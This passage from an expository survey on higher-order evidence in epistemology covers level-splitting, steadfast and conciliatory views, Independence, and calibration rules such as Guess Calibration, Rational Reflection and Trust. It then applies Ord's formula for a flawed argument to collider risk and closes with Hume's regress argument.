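| Steadfast | Stays confident | Stays confident |
| Confidence must fall | Becomes doubtful | Becomes doubtful |

### Keeping the conclusion while doubting the reasoning

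Level-splitting means keeping full confidence in a conclusion while believing the reasoning behind it was probably bad. Its defenders include Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Brian Weatherson and Timothy Williamson. The view is attractive because it uses each piece of evidence for the question it bears on. Aisha would use the readings to judge how much fuel she has and the altitude to judge how well she is reasoning.

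The result is epistemic akrasia, which is holding a belief while judging that it is probably irrational to hold it. Lasonen-Aarnio argues in *Enkrasia or evidentialism?* that the evidence sometimes calls for this, because evidence can mislead about anything, including what it supports. A stricter rule doesn't remove the problem. Suppose people may believe a claim only if it is likely on their evidence and there is at most a 50% chance that it isn't likely on that evidence. A claim might pass this test, with a 30% chance of not being likely on the evidence, even though the evidence makes it 95% likely that the claim fails the test. The rule would then allow someone to believe the claim while also believing that the rule forbids it.

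An example from Williamson makes akrasia look less strange. Chloe sees a clock with no marks and only a minute hand, which jumps from minute to minute. She can't tell exactly where it points. Suppose that, given her eyesight, it is rational for her to have a credence of 0.5 in the true position and 0.25 in each of its neighbours. The hand is at 20 minutes, and she responds rationally, so her credence in 20 is 0.5. She knows that if the hand is at 19 or 21, her credence in 20 ought to be only 0.25. Her best estimate of the rational credence in 20 is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, which is lower than her actual credence. Some philosophers reject the example because they think people can't be rationally unsure what their evidence is or what it supports.

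Even if the case is sound, it doesn't help Aisha much. Chloe can work out in advance that the rational credence will differ from the truth in this way, but Aisha has no such explanation for why a badly reasoned belief of hers should be true. Christensen's *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022) also defends akrasia in certain cases, but argues that typical akratic beliefs are irrational for some reason other than the akrasia itself.

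Horowitz objects that level-splitting would permit bootstrapping, in which people use a faculty's own answers to show that it is reliable. Suppose Aisha calculates the fuel for 20 routes at this altitude, stays confident of every answer, and so counts all 20 as right. If her answers were no better than coin tosses, the chance of getting all 20 right would be about one in a million, so she concludes that hypoxia doesn't affect her. But she hasn't checked any of the answers, and she would have given herself the same perfect record if half of them had been wrong.

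Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, describes how oddly a level-splitter might behave. A detective has clues that suggest the butler is innocent, but her assistant tells her that it is irrational to believe this. If she believes both that the butler is innocent and that it is irrational to believe so, she will decide to let him go and advise her colleagues to stop her. She could also combine the two beliefs into "the butler is innocent, but it is irrational for me to believe it", which almost everyone regards as irrational to believe. A level-splitter can deny that the detective may combine them, but it is plausible that people may combine what they rationally believe.

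Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that something is wrong with akratic people but thinks the fault lies in their dispositions. Someone who ignores strong signs of bad reasoning will usually go wrong, even if they happen to be right this time. This answers the charge that level-splitters see nothing to criticise in the pilot. It doesn't explain why the pilot isn't entitled to count her 20 answers as successes, if she was right to believe each of them.

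### Keeping both

Steadfast philosophers avoid akrasia by having Aisha dismiss the warning altogether. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Defeat and the Impossibility of Self-Misleading Evidence*, shows how two attractive principles limit what evidence can support. The first is that people's beliefs should fit their evidence, and the second is that people should not hold a belief they think they ought not to hold. Suppose Aisha's evidence decisively supported "I have enough fuel" and also supported "my evidence doesn't support believing that". The first principle would require her to believe that she has enough fuel and permit her to believe that she ought not to believe it. The second principle forbids holding both beliefs. So if both principles are true, no body of evidence can be this misleading about itself.

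This leaves open whether the readings or the warning should prevail. Skipper thinks the warning should, because it changes what it is rational to believe given the readings. Michael Titelbaum favours the readings, arguing that "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality", so a rational person can't be wrong about what rationality requires in her situation. One defence of this view is that people can always work out these requirements by thought alone. For example, Aisha can see that 900 is more than 750, and nothing she learns about her altitude is a reason to think otherwise. Whiting doubts that fallible people always have access to such reasons through thought alone, or that those reasons always outweigh evidence of a mistake.

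The main objection is that the steadfast pilot is dogmatic. She would behave the same way if she had made a mistake, and her passengers would have good reason to be angry. Tal, another defender of the steadfast view, relies partly on the irrationality of akrasia, but that supports lowering confidence in both beliefs just as well as keeping both. Thomas Kelly argues that dogmatism in such cases is not always irrational.

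Smithies defends steadfastness only for ideal thinkers. He agrees that Aisha's evidence still supports her conclusion, but thinks an ordinary pilot who ignores the warning can't hold that conclusion rationally. A belief is rational only if the person holding it is disposed to change it when the evidence changes. A pilot who tends to ignore warnings about hypoxia will probably also ignore a co-pilot who points out a routine slip on another day. An ideal thinker could hold firm exactly when she was right, but people can't identify those cases so reliably.

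Smithies compares Aisha to Professor Procrastinate, a character invented by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. It would be best for the professor to accept an invitation to review a book and finish on time. But he knows that if he accepts, he will probably never finish, so he should decline. In the same way, Smithies thinks Aisha should suspend judgment, even though it would be better to believe what her evidence supports if she could do so reliably. Schoenfield draws a related distinction between the best plan to follow and the best plan to make. Someone who needs to leave at 10:30 but always leaves half an hour later than planned should plan to leave at 10:00.

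Smithies and Lasonen-Aarnio disagree less about what Aisha should do than it appears from the table. Smithies wants her to suspend judgment, and Lasonen-Aarnio would criticise her if she did not respond to the danger. They mainly disagree about whether her conclusion would still count as rational or as knowledge if she kept it.

### Letting confidence fall

Christensen and Elga think that Aisha should become less confident that she has enough fuel. Elga argues that the warning is evidence that she has violated her own standards. She already thinks that calculating while short of oxygen is a bad way to reach conclusions, so she doesn't need to adopt anyone else's view of good reasoning to doubt her conclusion. The view also avoids bootstrapping and dogmatism.

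The case for lowering confidence still has to address the entailment argument. Christensen accepts the argument's conclusion. He thinks the requirement to believe what one's evidence entails conflicts with the requirement to heed a warning that one's reasoning may be faulty, so no response is fully rational, although lowering confidence is the best one available. Whiting notes that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can do whatever they ought to do. It also seems unfair to call someone irrational when she had no way to avoid it.

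Lasonen-Aarnio has a more general objection. Suppose the rule is that people should believe what they have correctly calculated, except when they have evidence of hypoxia. Aisha could then get evidence that she is misapplying this rule, so it needs another exception, and so on. Ranking the rules doesn't help, because she could also doubt her ranking. A single complete rule could specify the right response to every situation, including every doubt, but no one could grasp such a rule, and it would be immune to doubt. Lasonen-Aarnio asks why, if we accept a rule that nobody may doubt, we shouldn't accept the one that requires Aisha to believe what her readings support. Darren Bradley has defended the complete rule against this objection. In any case, even if something must be exempt from doubt, that isn't a good reason to exempt arithmetic that pilots get wrong half the time.

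Another objection is that the view undermines itself. Suppose Sam accepts the principle that people should lower their confidence when they have evidence that they reasoned badly. Many able philosophers reject this principle, and Sam takes their disagreement as evidence that he reasoned badly about it. By the principle, he should become less confident in the principle itself. But if he abandons it, he loses his reason for abandoning it, so he should accept it again, and the cycle repeats. A conflict also arises if he gets evidence at the same time that he reasoned badly about some other belief. The principle requires him to lower his confidence in that belief, but his doubt about the principle seems to require him to lower it less or not at all.

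Elga replies that the principle is exempt from its own demands. He defends this exemption, which sounds like special pleading, by arguing that our most basic methods of forming beliefs must recommend themselves. A method that recommended a rival would require people to follow both it and the rival.

Christensen denies that Sam has to enter the cycle. The principle can be true, and can apply to Sam, even while he rationally doubts it. He should then keep following it, just as a motorist who comes to doubt the speed limit still has to obey it. Sam then ends up with beliefs he suspects are irrational, so Christensen has to accept some akrasia. Other philosophers suggest that Sam's attitude to the principle need not be a belief, so evidence that undermines beliefs may not undermine it.

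Neither reply gives Aisha a reason to ignore her altitude. The objection concerns someone who also doubts the principle for how to respond to doubt. Aisha accepted that principle while on the ground, so hypoxia at the controls gives her no special reason to doubt it.

### What the reasoner has to set aside

Aisha might accept that confidence should fall when a calculation is probably wrong but deny that hers is probably wrong. She could argue, "Pilots at this altitude are right half the time. I concluded that I have enough fuel, and the readings show that I do, so this must be one of the times when a pilot is right." Schoenfield's *Deferring to Doubt* calls this the "lucky me" response and illustrates it with a detective who has been up all night and decides that Lucy is the thief, although the detective's record on such nights is no better than chance.

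Each step of the argument follows from the evidence, but if we accept it, no warning will ever have much effect. The usual remedy is Independence, the principle that a reasoner judging its own reliability must set aside the reasoning in question. Schoenfield argues that anyone who thinks the detective should return to 50% needs this principle. If the detective instead treated her tiredness as further evidence and revised in the standard way, her confidence would fall only partway, because she would still be relying on her reading of the clues.

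It is hard to specify what one must set aside. If Aisha set aside everything about her calculation, she would lose evidence about how likely she was to get it right. Elga would let her consider how absurd an answer seems and whether the problem invites a common mistake. For example, if she had concluded that she needed 75,000 litres of fuel for a five-hour flight in a small plane, she could reject the answer without redoing the calculation.

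Aisha also cannot simply set aside the first-order evidence, because a single piece of evidence can have several uses. The reading of 900 litres is an input to the calculation, but it also shows that the calculation involves a round number, which makes a slip less likely. She should ignore what she derived from the reading but may still use the fact that the number was round. Christensen has worked on formulations that make this distinction, but there is no simple one that everyone accepts.

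Kelly objects that Independence makes rationality too easy. Someone who miscalculates and then drops to 50% confidence after a warning has the same credence as someone who made no mistakes and received the same warning. Christensen replies that their final credences can be equally appropriate even though the person who made no mistakes has been more rational overall.

The principle may also have limits. If a warning cast doubt on all of Aisha's reasoning, she would have nothing left to assess the warning with. Elga makes a similar point about morality. To conclude that all our moral beliefs are unreliable, we would need an independent standard to judge them by, and he thinks setting them all aside would leave too little to provide one.

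Christensen and Katia Vavova distinguish two versions of the principle, which have very different consequences:

- People should lower their confidence to the extent that they *lack* good independent reason to think they are right.
- People should lower their confidence to the extent that they *have* good independent reason to think they are mistaken.

If we had to doubt every conclusion we had no independent reason to trust, we would end up as sceptics. Everyone expects the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has. If we set aside our habit of expecting the future to resemble the past, we have no reason to think this expectation is right, so we would have to give it up. Elga identifies the same step in sceptical arguments generally, from "I have no independent reason to think I avoided error" to "I shouldn't be confident that I avoided it".

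The version about having reasons avoids this result because, if we set aside induction, we have no evidence that the sun won't rise. Aisha, by contrast, knows the error rate of pilots at her altitude independently of her calculation. By the same test, a measured rate of mistakes gives a reasoner grounds for doubting its answer, but merely thinking that it could be wrong does not.

### Whether accuracy settles when to doubt

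*Deferring to Doubt* argues that a reasoner who cares only about accuracy has no reason to draw the line here, even though it looks like a sensible place. Suppose Aisha is deciding whether to adopt the credence she would have without her calculation. She has to either use the calculation in making that decision or set it aside.

If she uses the calculation, she is 99% confident that she has enough fuel. By her own estimate, moving to 50% would worsen her expected Brier score from about 0.01 to 0.25, so setting the calculation aside looks like a mistake. If she has already set it aside, she is 50% confident. Moving to 99% would then worsen her expected score from 0.25 to about 0.49, so going back looks like a mistake. Whichever credence she starts with seems best to her.

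The same holds for the sunrise. Someone who relies on induction will see no gain in accuracy from setting it aside, and someone who has set it aside and has a credence of 0.5 will see none from becoming more confident. This is true whether the doubt came from a known error rate or only from a lack of independent support. Schoenfield considers the reply that Aisha could decide from a neutral position between the two, but answers that no such position exists, because a set of commitments either includes the calculation or doesn't.

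She also rejects a proposal from her own earlier work. It holds that a person who sets aside induction may become confident about the sunrise again, because they have no definite credence about it, perhaps only the whole range from 0 to 1. The detective with two equally likely suspects may not become confident again, because he or she is left with a definite credence of 0.5. But the proposal fails against some sceptics, who hold that people with no reason to favour either possibility should give each a credence of 0.5.

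Schoenfield concludes that people who have such doubts about a belief may either give it up or keep it. She allows that the version of Independence about having reasons might still be a truth about rationality. But she argues that truth-seekers can't use it to decide what to do, because their starting point has already fixed the answer by the time they ask.

She contrasts the reasoner's position with that of a designer programming a robot to explore Mars. A designer who is certain that the robot will work perfectly should program it to ignore any Martians who report that robots like it tend to malfunction. A designer who thinks that a low battery makes the robot's calculations no better than chance should program it to discard any result it reaches on a low battery and return to its earlier probability. The designer shouldn't program it to set aside all its information about Earth, because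 it would never get that information back. The designer can choose among these policies by their expected accuracy because the designer doesn't rely on the robot's calculation to judge the robot.

Schoenfield warns that this doesn't answer a sceptic, since the designer relies on induction to predict how the robot will behave. But an operator deciding how far to trust a program's arithmetic isn't trying to answer a sceptic, and can use the program's measured error rate.

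## How far confidence should fall

Knowing an error rate doesn't settle what credence to adopt. Philosophers have proposed several rules for getting from one to the other, and Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, describe a case that we can use to compare them. Anton, an anaesthetist, has to choose between two doses, A and B. He works through some complicated medical evidence and concludes, correctly, that it supports B. Suppose he is 95% confident. Then the hospital's chef rushes in and confesses to slipping mushrooms into Anton's frittata that distort people's reasoning. Doctors who have eaten them choose the right dose only 60% of the time. (The mushrooms were in fact harmless porcini, but neither man knows this.)

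### Matching confidence to reliability

The simplest rule, which Roger White has discussed without quite endorsing, is that a reasoner's credence in a conclusion should equal their prior expected reliability on the question. Sliwa and Horowitz call this Guess Calibration. Expected reliability is the reasoner's best estimate of how often they are right on questions of this kind in these conditions. If Anton thought the mushrooms equally likely to cut doctors' accuracy to 50% or to 70%, he would take the average, 60%. "Prior" means that the estimate doesn't rely on the reasoning in question, as Independence requires. Under this rule, his credence in B falls from 0.95 to 0.60.

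Guess Calibration has trouble with people who misread their evidence. Anton's colleague Anna has the same evidence as he does and has eaten the same mushrooms, but she misreads the evidence and concludes that A is right. Under the rule, she should have a credence of 0.60 in A and is no less rational than Anton. The problem is worse without the mushrooms. Suppose a doctor with an excellent record looks at evidence that supports B to degree 0.8, makes her first mistake in years, and ends up 80% confident of A. Her expected reliability is also 80%, so she satisfies the rule. Sliwa and Horowitz object that having no reason to doubt oneself can't make a misreading rational.

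### When an adviser disagrees

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) proposes a related rule for people who find that someone else has reached a different answer. Their confidence that they are right should equal the probability they would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in such a disagreement. He calls this the equal weight view, because two people who consider each other equally good judges should each be 50% confident that they are right.

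The rule also covers judges who differ in reliability. Suppose a colleague who skipped breakfast is right 90% of the time and chooses A, and that the two doctors' errors are independent. There are only two doses, so when the doctors disagree, exactly one is right. The chance that Anton is right and the colleague is wrong is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Anton's credence in B should therefore be 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.36), or about 0.14, and he should give the patient dose A.

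Elga defends the rule by imagining two friends who judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the results. If one of them could be 70% confident of being right in each disagreement, that friend would eventually be almost certain of being the better judge merely from having disagreed so often, which is another case of bootstrapping.

Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The one who got $28 surely doesn't have to drop to 50% confidence. Elga argues that this is consistent with the rule, because the absurdity of the other answer is one of the circumstances of the disagreement. Before doing the sum, this person would have expected to be right in most disagreements where the friend's answer looked insane. But if each finds the other's answer insane, and past disagreements of that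 kind have gone either way equally often, then 50% is correct.

Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, found a different fault. The result can depend on the order in which evidence arrives. Suppose a blood test favours B by nine to one. If Anton gets the result after a disagreement with an equal has taken him to 50%, it raises his credence in B to 90%. If he gets it before the disagreement, it is part of the reasoning he has to set aside, so he ends up at 50%. On this simple application of the rule, the same information leads him to different credences.

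### Starting from what the evidence supports

Sliwa and Horowitz want a rule that distinguishes Anton from Anna. Under their Evidential Calibration, when the evidence favours q over not-q, a person's credence in q should equal the expected reliability of their educated guess, which is the answer they find most probable. The evidence favours B, so Anton and Anna should both have a credence of 0.60 in B, even though Anna thinks the evidence favours A.

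Roush points out that Anna can't follow this rule. She has already misread the evidence, and she can't tell from the news about the mushrooms whether she did or in which direction. The rule also uses only the direction of the evidence. If the evidence had supported B to degree 0.55 instead of 0.95, the rule would still give 0.60.

Christensen's Idealized Thermometer Model makes more use of the strength of the evidence. It treats a credence like the reading of a thermometer that may be faulty. Roughly, we take the credence that the first-order evidence really supports, and ask how probable the conclusion is when someone in these conditions gives that reading. Suppose doctors on mushrooms are right 60% of the time when they feel 95% confident, and 52% of the time when they feel 70% confident. Then the credence in B should be 0.60 if the evidence supports B to degree 0.95, and 0.52 if it supports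 B to degree 0.70. Anna is no better off, because she doesn't know what her reading should have been. A simpler version of the model starts from the reading the person actually gave, so it faces the same objection as Guess Calibration.

### Correcting one's own reading

Roush's rule also starts from the credence a person actually has. For each level of confidence x, she considers the objective probability y that q is true when this person believes q to degree x. The rule is:

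P(q | P(q) = x, and the objective probability of q when P(q) = x is y) = y

A person who learns that y differs from x should therefore move from x to y. This correction lowered the 90% given by Brier's rain forecaster to 50%. If mushroom-eating doctors who feel 95% confident are right 60% of the time, Anton should move to 0.60 in B and Anna to 0.60 in A. The rule can also raise confidence. Someone who is right 85% of the time when 70% confident should move up to 0.85.

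Roush derives the rule from David Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires people to match their credences to their estimates of the objective chances. If I believe q to degree x, and the chance of q when I believe it to that degree is y, I should take the chance of q to be y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the first-order evidence still matters because it produced the credence that needs correcting.

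This derivation is hard to apply to arithmetic. The objective probability that 17 × 24 + 92 = 500 is 1, whatever anyone thinks. Read literally, the rule requires certainty from anyone who knows this probability and gives no guidance to anyone else. To use it on a calculation, we have to replace the single claim with a class of claims, such as "answers that I reach with 95% confidence on problems like this one". The result then depends on how we choose the class.

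| Rule | Anton, who concluded B | Anna, who concluded A |
|---|---|---|
| Guess Calibration | 0.60 in B | 0.60 in A |
| Evidential Calibration | 0.60 in B | 0.60 in B |
| Idealized Thermometer Model | 0.60 in B | 0.60 in B |
| Roush's rule | 0.60 in B | 0.60 in A |

All four rules give the same size of drop, except in Anna's case. Evidential Calibration and the Idealized Thermometer Model suit an examiner who knows the right answer and wants to say which doctor did better. A doctor deciding what to prescribe has only her own verdict to go on, so she needs Guess Calibration or Roush's rule, even though following either one won't make bad reasoning good.

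### Deferring to what is rational

Other philosophers tie confidence to what it is rational to believe, rather than to reliability. The two standards often support the same level of confidence, but not always. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* describes a drug that makes a doctor miss important symptoms. The doctor may reason perfectly from the symptoms she notices and still be unreliable.

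Rational Reflection is the simplest rule of this kind:

P(q | the rational credence in q is t) = t

Suppose Anton thinks there is a 60% chance that an ideally rational doctor would have a credence of 0.95 in B on this evidence, and a 40% chance that it would be 0.05. His own credence should be the weighted average, 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. This is close to his reliability, because a rational reading of medical evidence is usually a good guide to the truth.

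Rational Reflection and a reliability rule give different results in Williamson's example of Chloe and the unmarked clock. When the hand is at 20 minutes, her rational credence in 20 is 0.5, but her best estimate of the rational credence is only 0.375. Rational Reflection doesn't allow her to have a credence of 0.5 with that estimate. If people with her eyesight pick the right minute half the time, a reliability rule gives her 0.5. That credence is also more accurate, since her expected Brier score for "the hand is where I think it is" (lower is better) is 0.25 with a credence of 0.5 and about 0.27 with a credence of 0.375.

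Rational Reflection goes wrong here because it counts the same uncertainty twice. Chloe's credence of 0.5 already allows for the chance that the hand is at 19 or 21. The estimate of 0.375 allows for it again, since she would rationally be less confident of 20 if the hand were at one of those positions.

Kevin Dorst's handbook survey *Higher-Order Evidence* (2020) contains a more extreme version. A clock has twelve unmarked positions, and someone sets its single hand at random. A glance narrows the possibilities to the true position and the one on either side, all equally likely. If the hand is at 2, the viewer can't distinguish 1, 2 and 3, so it is rational to be two-thirds confident that the number is odd. If the hand is at 3, the possibilities are 2, 3 and 4, so the rational credence in "odd" is one third. At every position, the rational credence favours the wrong answer. A viewer who learned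 that the rational credence in "odd" was two thirds should therefore be certain that the number is even, but Rational Reflection requires them to be two-thirds confident that it is odd.

Anyone who glances at this clock and bets at even odds on the answer the glance supports will lose every time, and would do better not to look. Anyone who kept a record of the bets would soon notice the problem. People who conclude "odd" are right 0% of the time, so a viewer who follows Guess Calibration will conclude "even" instead and start winning, without needing a theory of what it is rational to think after a glance.

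The philosophers who reject the clock cases could take this as support. A viewer who knows how the clock works and can tell which answer she favours can deduce the truth, so perhaps the glance never supported the wrong answer. If these philosophers are right, Rational Reflection survives, but only because a rational person is never unsure what is rational. The rule would then cover only people who have no doubts like Anton's.

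### Repairing the rule

Rational Reflection has the same difficulty in cases that don't involve clocks. In an example from Dorst's survey, an argument may be good or bad, and the rational credence that it is good is 0.8 if it is good and 0.4 if it is bad. Someone who learns that the rational credence is 0.8 can infer that the argument is good and should become certain of it, so 0.8 is rational only for someone who doesn't know that it is the rational credence.

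Elga's New Rational Reflection allows for this. Where P′ is a candidate for the ideal set of credences, the rule is:

P(q | P′ is ideal) = P′(q | P′ is ideal)

We defer to what the ideal thinker would believe after learning that they are the ideal thinker. In the example, both sides equal 1 when the argument is good. Dorst (2018) proves in *Higher-Order Uncertainty* that this rule is equivalent to averaging the credences that might be rational for a person without any doubts about what is rational, weighted by how probable the person thinks each one is. If there is a 75% chance that this credence is 0.8 and a 25% chance that it is 0.4, the person's credence should be 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. If we read Anton's 0.95 and 0.05 as credences free of such doubts, his answer is still 0.59.

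The repaired rule permits too much. It allows the twelve-position clock, where the rational credence is always on the wrong side, and Dorst's case of two sycophants, Sybil and Phan. Exactly one of them is rational, and each is 90% confident that the other is the rational one. If Sybil is the rational one, it is rational to be 90% confident both that Phan is and that one ought not to be confident of this. Christensen has a more basic objection. A person might give a small chance of being correct to a theory of rationality that recommends believing whatever makes people happy, but that theory shouldn't influence their beliefs about fuel or medicine.

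Dorst's own proposal, Trust, requires less precision and more connection with the truth:

P(q | the rational credence in q is at least t) ≥ t

The same must hold after learning any further fact. If Anton learns that the rational credence in B, taking the mushrooms into account, is at least 0.6, his own credence should be at least 0.6. Trust rules out the twelve-position clock, where learning that the rational credence in "odd" is at least two thirds should reduce one's own credence in "odd" to zero. It rules out the sycophants for the same reason.

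Trust may still be too strict. Williamson and Nilanjan Das have cases that work roughly like this. A plane has two gauges, and the pilot can tell when a gauge works but not when it is broken. If both are broken, all four combinations of working and broken gauges look equally likely to her. If exactly one is broken, it is rational to be 50% confident that both work, and if both work, it is rational to be certain of it. Suppose she learns that the rational credence in "both work" is at least 50%. This rules out only the case where both are broken and leaves three equally likely cases, so her credence should be one third. Trust requires at least one half. Trust would allow the same case if "both work" were twice as likely as each of the other combinations, but it is odd for a principle of rationality to depend on how often gauges break.

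Ben Levinstein has shown that Trust holds exactly when a person expects the rational credences to be at least as accurate as their own, however they value accuracy. This suggests that rationality deserves deference because it leads to the truth, and only as far as it does. The reliability rules are based directly on how well reasoning leads to the truth, which people can measure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia remarks, nobody could measure the rational credences this way, because perfectly rational people are too hard to find. Trust also sets only a minimum, so it doesn't determine whether Anton should stop at 0.6 or at 0.7.

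### Which record to use

A problem belongs to many classes, and a reasoner may be more reliable on some than on others. Philosophers and statisticians call the choice between these classes the reference-class problem. For example, if a program has just solved an algebra problem in 100 steps and its operator has marked 1,000 of its earlier answers, the operator could estimate its reliability from all 1,000, from only the algebra answers, or from only the answers that took about 100 steps.

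| Earlier problems | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |
| Algebra problems | 200 | 156 | 78% |
| Algebra problems of about 100 steps | 20 | 12 | 60% |

Based on these three records, the new answer has a 92%, 78% or 60% chance of being right. The chance of error is five times as high on the narrowest record (40%) as on the broadest (8%).

The narrowest record is the most relevant, but it contains only 20 problems, and a program whose true accuracy was 40% or 80% could still get 12 of them right. The operator can combine the records by counting the broader one as a limited number of extra cases. If the general algebra record counts as 20 extra cases, it adds 0.78 × 20 = 15.6 right answers, and the estimate is (12 + 15.6) ÷ 40 = 69%. If the operator had 200 long problems with the same 60% accuracy, the estimate would be about 62%, because the broader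 record would matter less. The number of extra cases is a judgment, and the operator has reason to choose fewer than 20 because every step in a long problem is another chance to go wrong.

The operator can't keep narrowing the class forever. If it contains only this problem and this chain of reasoning, the accuracy is either 0% or 100%, and the operator has to solve the problem to find out which. Elga sets a similar limit in his account of disagreement. A person judging their own reliability may consider how much scratch paper they had, how much coffee they drank, how sure they felt and whether the sum involved carrying many ones, but may not describe the circumstances in so much detail that they have to think through the disputed question again. A good class is therefore about as narrow as the operator can make it without redoing the work, provided it still contains enough cases.

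A reasoner can also estimate its reliability from only those cases where it reached the same answer. Suppose 80 out of 100 patients like Anton's need dose A and 20 need dose B, and doctors on mushrooms are right about 60% of each group. They will correctly choose B for 12 patients and wrongly choose it for 32. Their overall accuracy is 60%, but when they choose B they are right only 12 times out of 44, or 27%. If Anton knows these figures, his credence in B should be 0.27. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a reliability estimate must account for such base rates. A doctor who uses only the overall figure will be far too confident of unusual diagnoses.

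### When the result is itself a probability

Anton concluded that a particular dose is right. A calculation can also produce a probability, such as one chance in a billion that an experiment causes a disaster. An error in the reasoning then makes the probability unreliable, but it doesn't mean the disaster will happen. Ord and colleagues give a formula for this situation.

Let X be "the disaster happens" and A be "the argument is sound". If X happens, it happens either with A true or with A false, and never both, so:

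P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X | A) × P(A), and likewise for not A. Substituting gives:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. Then:

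P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The correction matters only for extreme probabilities. With the same chance of a flaw, a reported risk of 10% becomes 9.99%. Doubt about an argument can lower a probability as well as raise it, but a reported risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion.

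Published work suggests that a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, but Cokol, Iossifov and co-workers estimated in 2007 that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for fraud, but 62% of those between 1982 and 2002 were for honest errors. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share of papers with flaws is higher than the retraction rate. Smaller errors are much more common. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes. A bug in a search routine in the standard Java libraries went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very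 long lists.

### The collider

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some critics feared could destroy the Earth, for example by creating "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists calculated that the chance of this was less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each of the roughly 30 steps in their argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

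The safety case did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived billions of years of natural collisions with cosmic rays. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. They corrected for this and still found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year.

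The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider was that it would create a black hole. A 2008 safety analysis gave three arguments against the danger. First, several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. Second, if it didn't evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped similar black holes produced by cosmic rays without being destroyed. Third, if it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, either it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument matters only if the previous ones fail.

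They still thought that the analysis shouldn't settle the question. Suppose we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider. A disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the world's population at the time, so its probability must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is only 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below about 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low, and in the 2010 journal version they conclude that the risks are larger than the official estimates. The collider has since run for years without a disaster. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument implies that this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to record a disaster.

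The weak point in the calculation is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. The answer depends heavily on it, as we can see by keeping the reported risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
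| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

An error rate can't supply this number. It is the credence a person would have without the argument, based only on their other evidence, and people may reasonably disagree about it by several orders of magnitude for an unprecedented experiment. Failing to show that 0.15% is low enough also doesn't show that the true figure is higher. The formula proves that the risk isn't simply the report's figure, but not that the collider was too dangerous to run.

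A second argument can help more than a better guess at P(X | not A). If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster when both are flawed is one in a thousand, doubt about the arguments adds only one in a billion to the risk. The arguments must be independent for this to hold, and two that rely on the same theory of gravity could both be flawed if that theory is wrong.

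For an ordinary calculation, an operator can count how often flawed working still leads to the right answer. Suppose the working is sound with probability 0.85, and sound working always gives the right answer. If the question is yes-or-no and flawed working is right half the time, credence in the answer should be 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.93. If the answer is a six-digit number, flawed working will almost never produce it by luck, so credence should stay close to 0.85.

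## Whether the doubt repeats without end

The operator who estimated a program's accuracy at 69% had to decide which earlier problems to count and how much weight to give them, and could have decided badly. If a reasoner must allow for mistakes in its answer, it seems it must also allow for mistakes in that allowance, and so on. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in "Of scepticism with regard to reason", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that anyone who followed this reasoning through would end up believing nothing.

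### From arithmetic to probability to nothing

Peter Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, divides Hume's case into an Uncertainty Argument and a Regress Argument. The Uncertainty Argument starts from the premise that the rules of arithmetic are certain but people sometimes misapply them. People should therefore judge each result by "a kind of history of all the instances" in which their understanding has been right or wrong. Confidence in a calculation then depends on the person's record and the difficulty of the problem, and "all knowledge degenerates into probability". Hume thought that expert mathematicians already behave this way, growing more confident of a new proof each time they go through it and more confident still when their friends approve it.

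Millican illustrates this with a quadratic equation. Suppose someone works out that the equation's only positive solution is 16. A wrong answer will cost them $1,000, but they can insure against the loss. If they got 95% of such equations right in their marked schoolwork, the expected loss is 0.05 × $1,000, so $50 is a fair price for the insurance.

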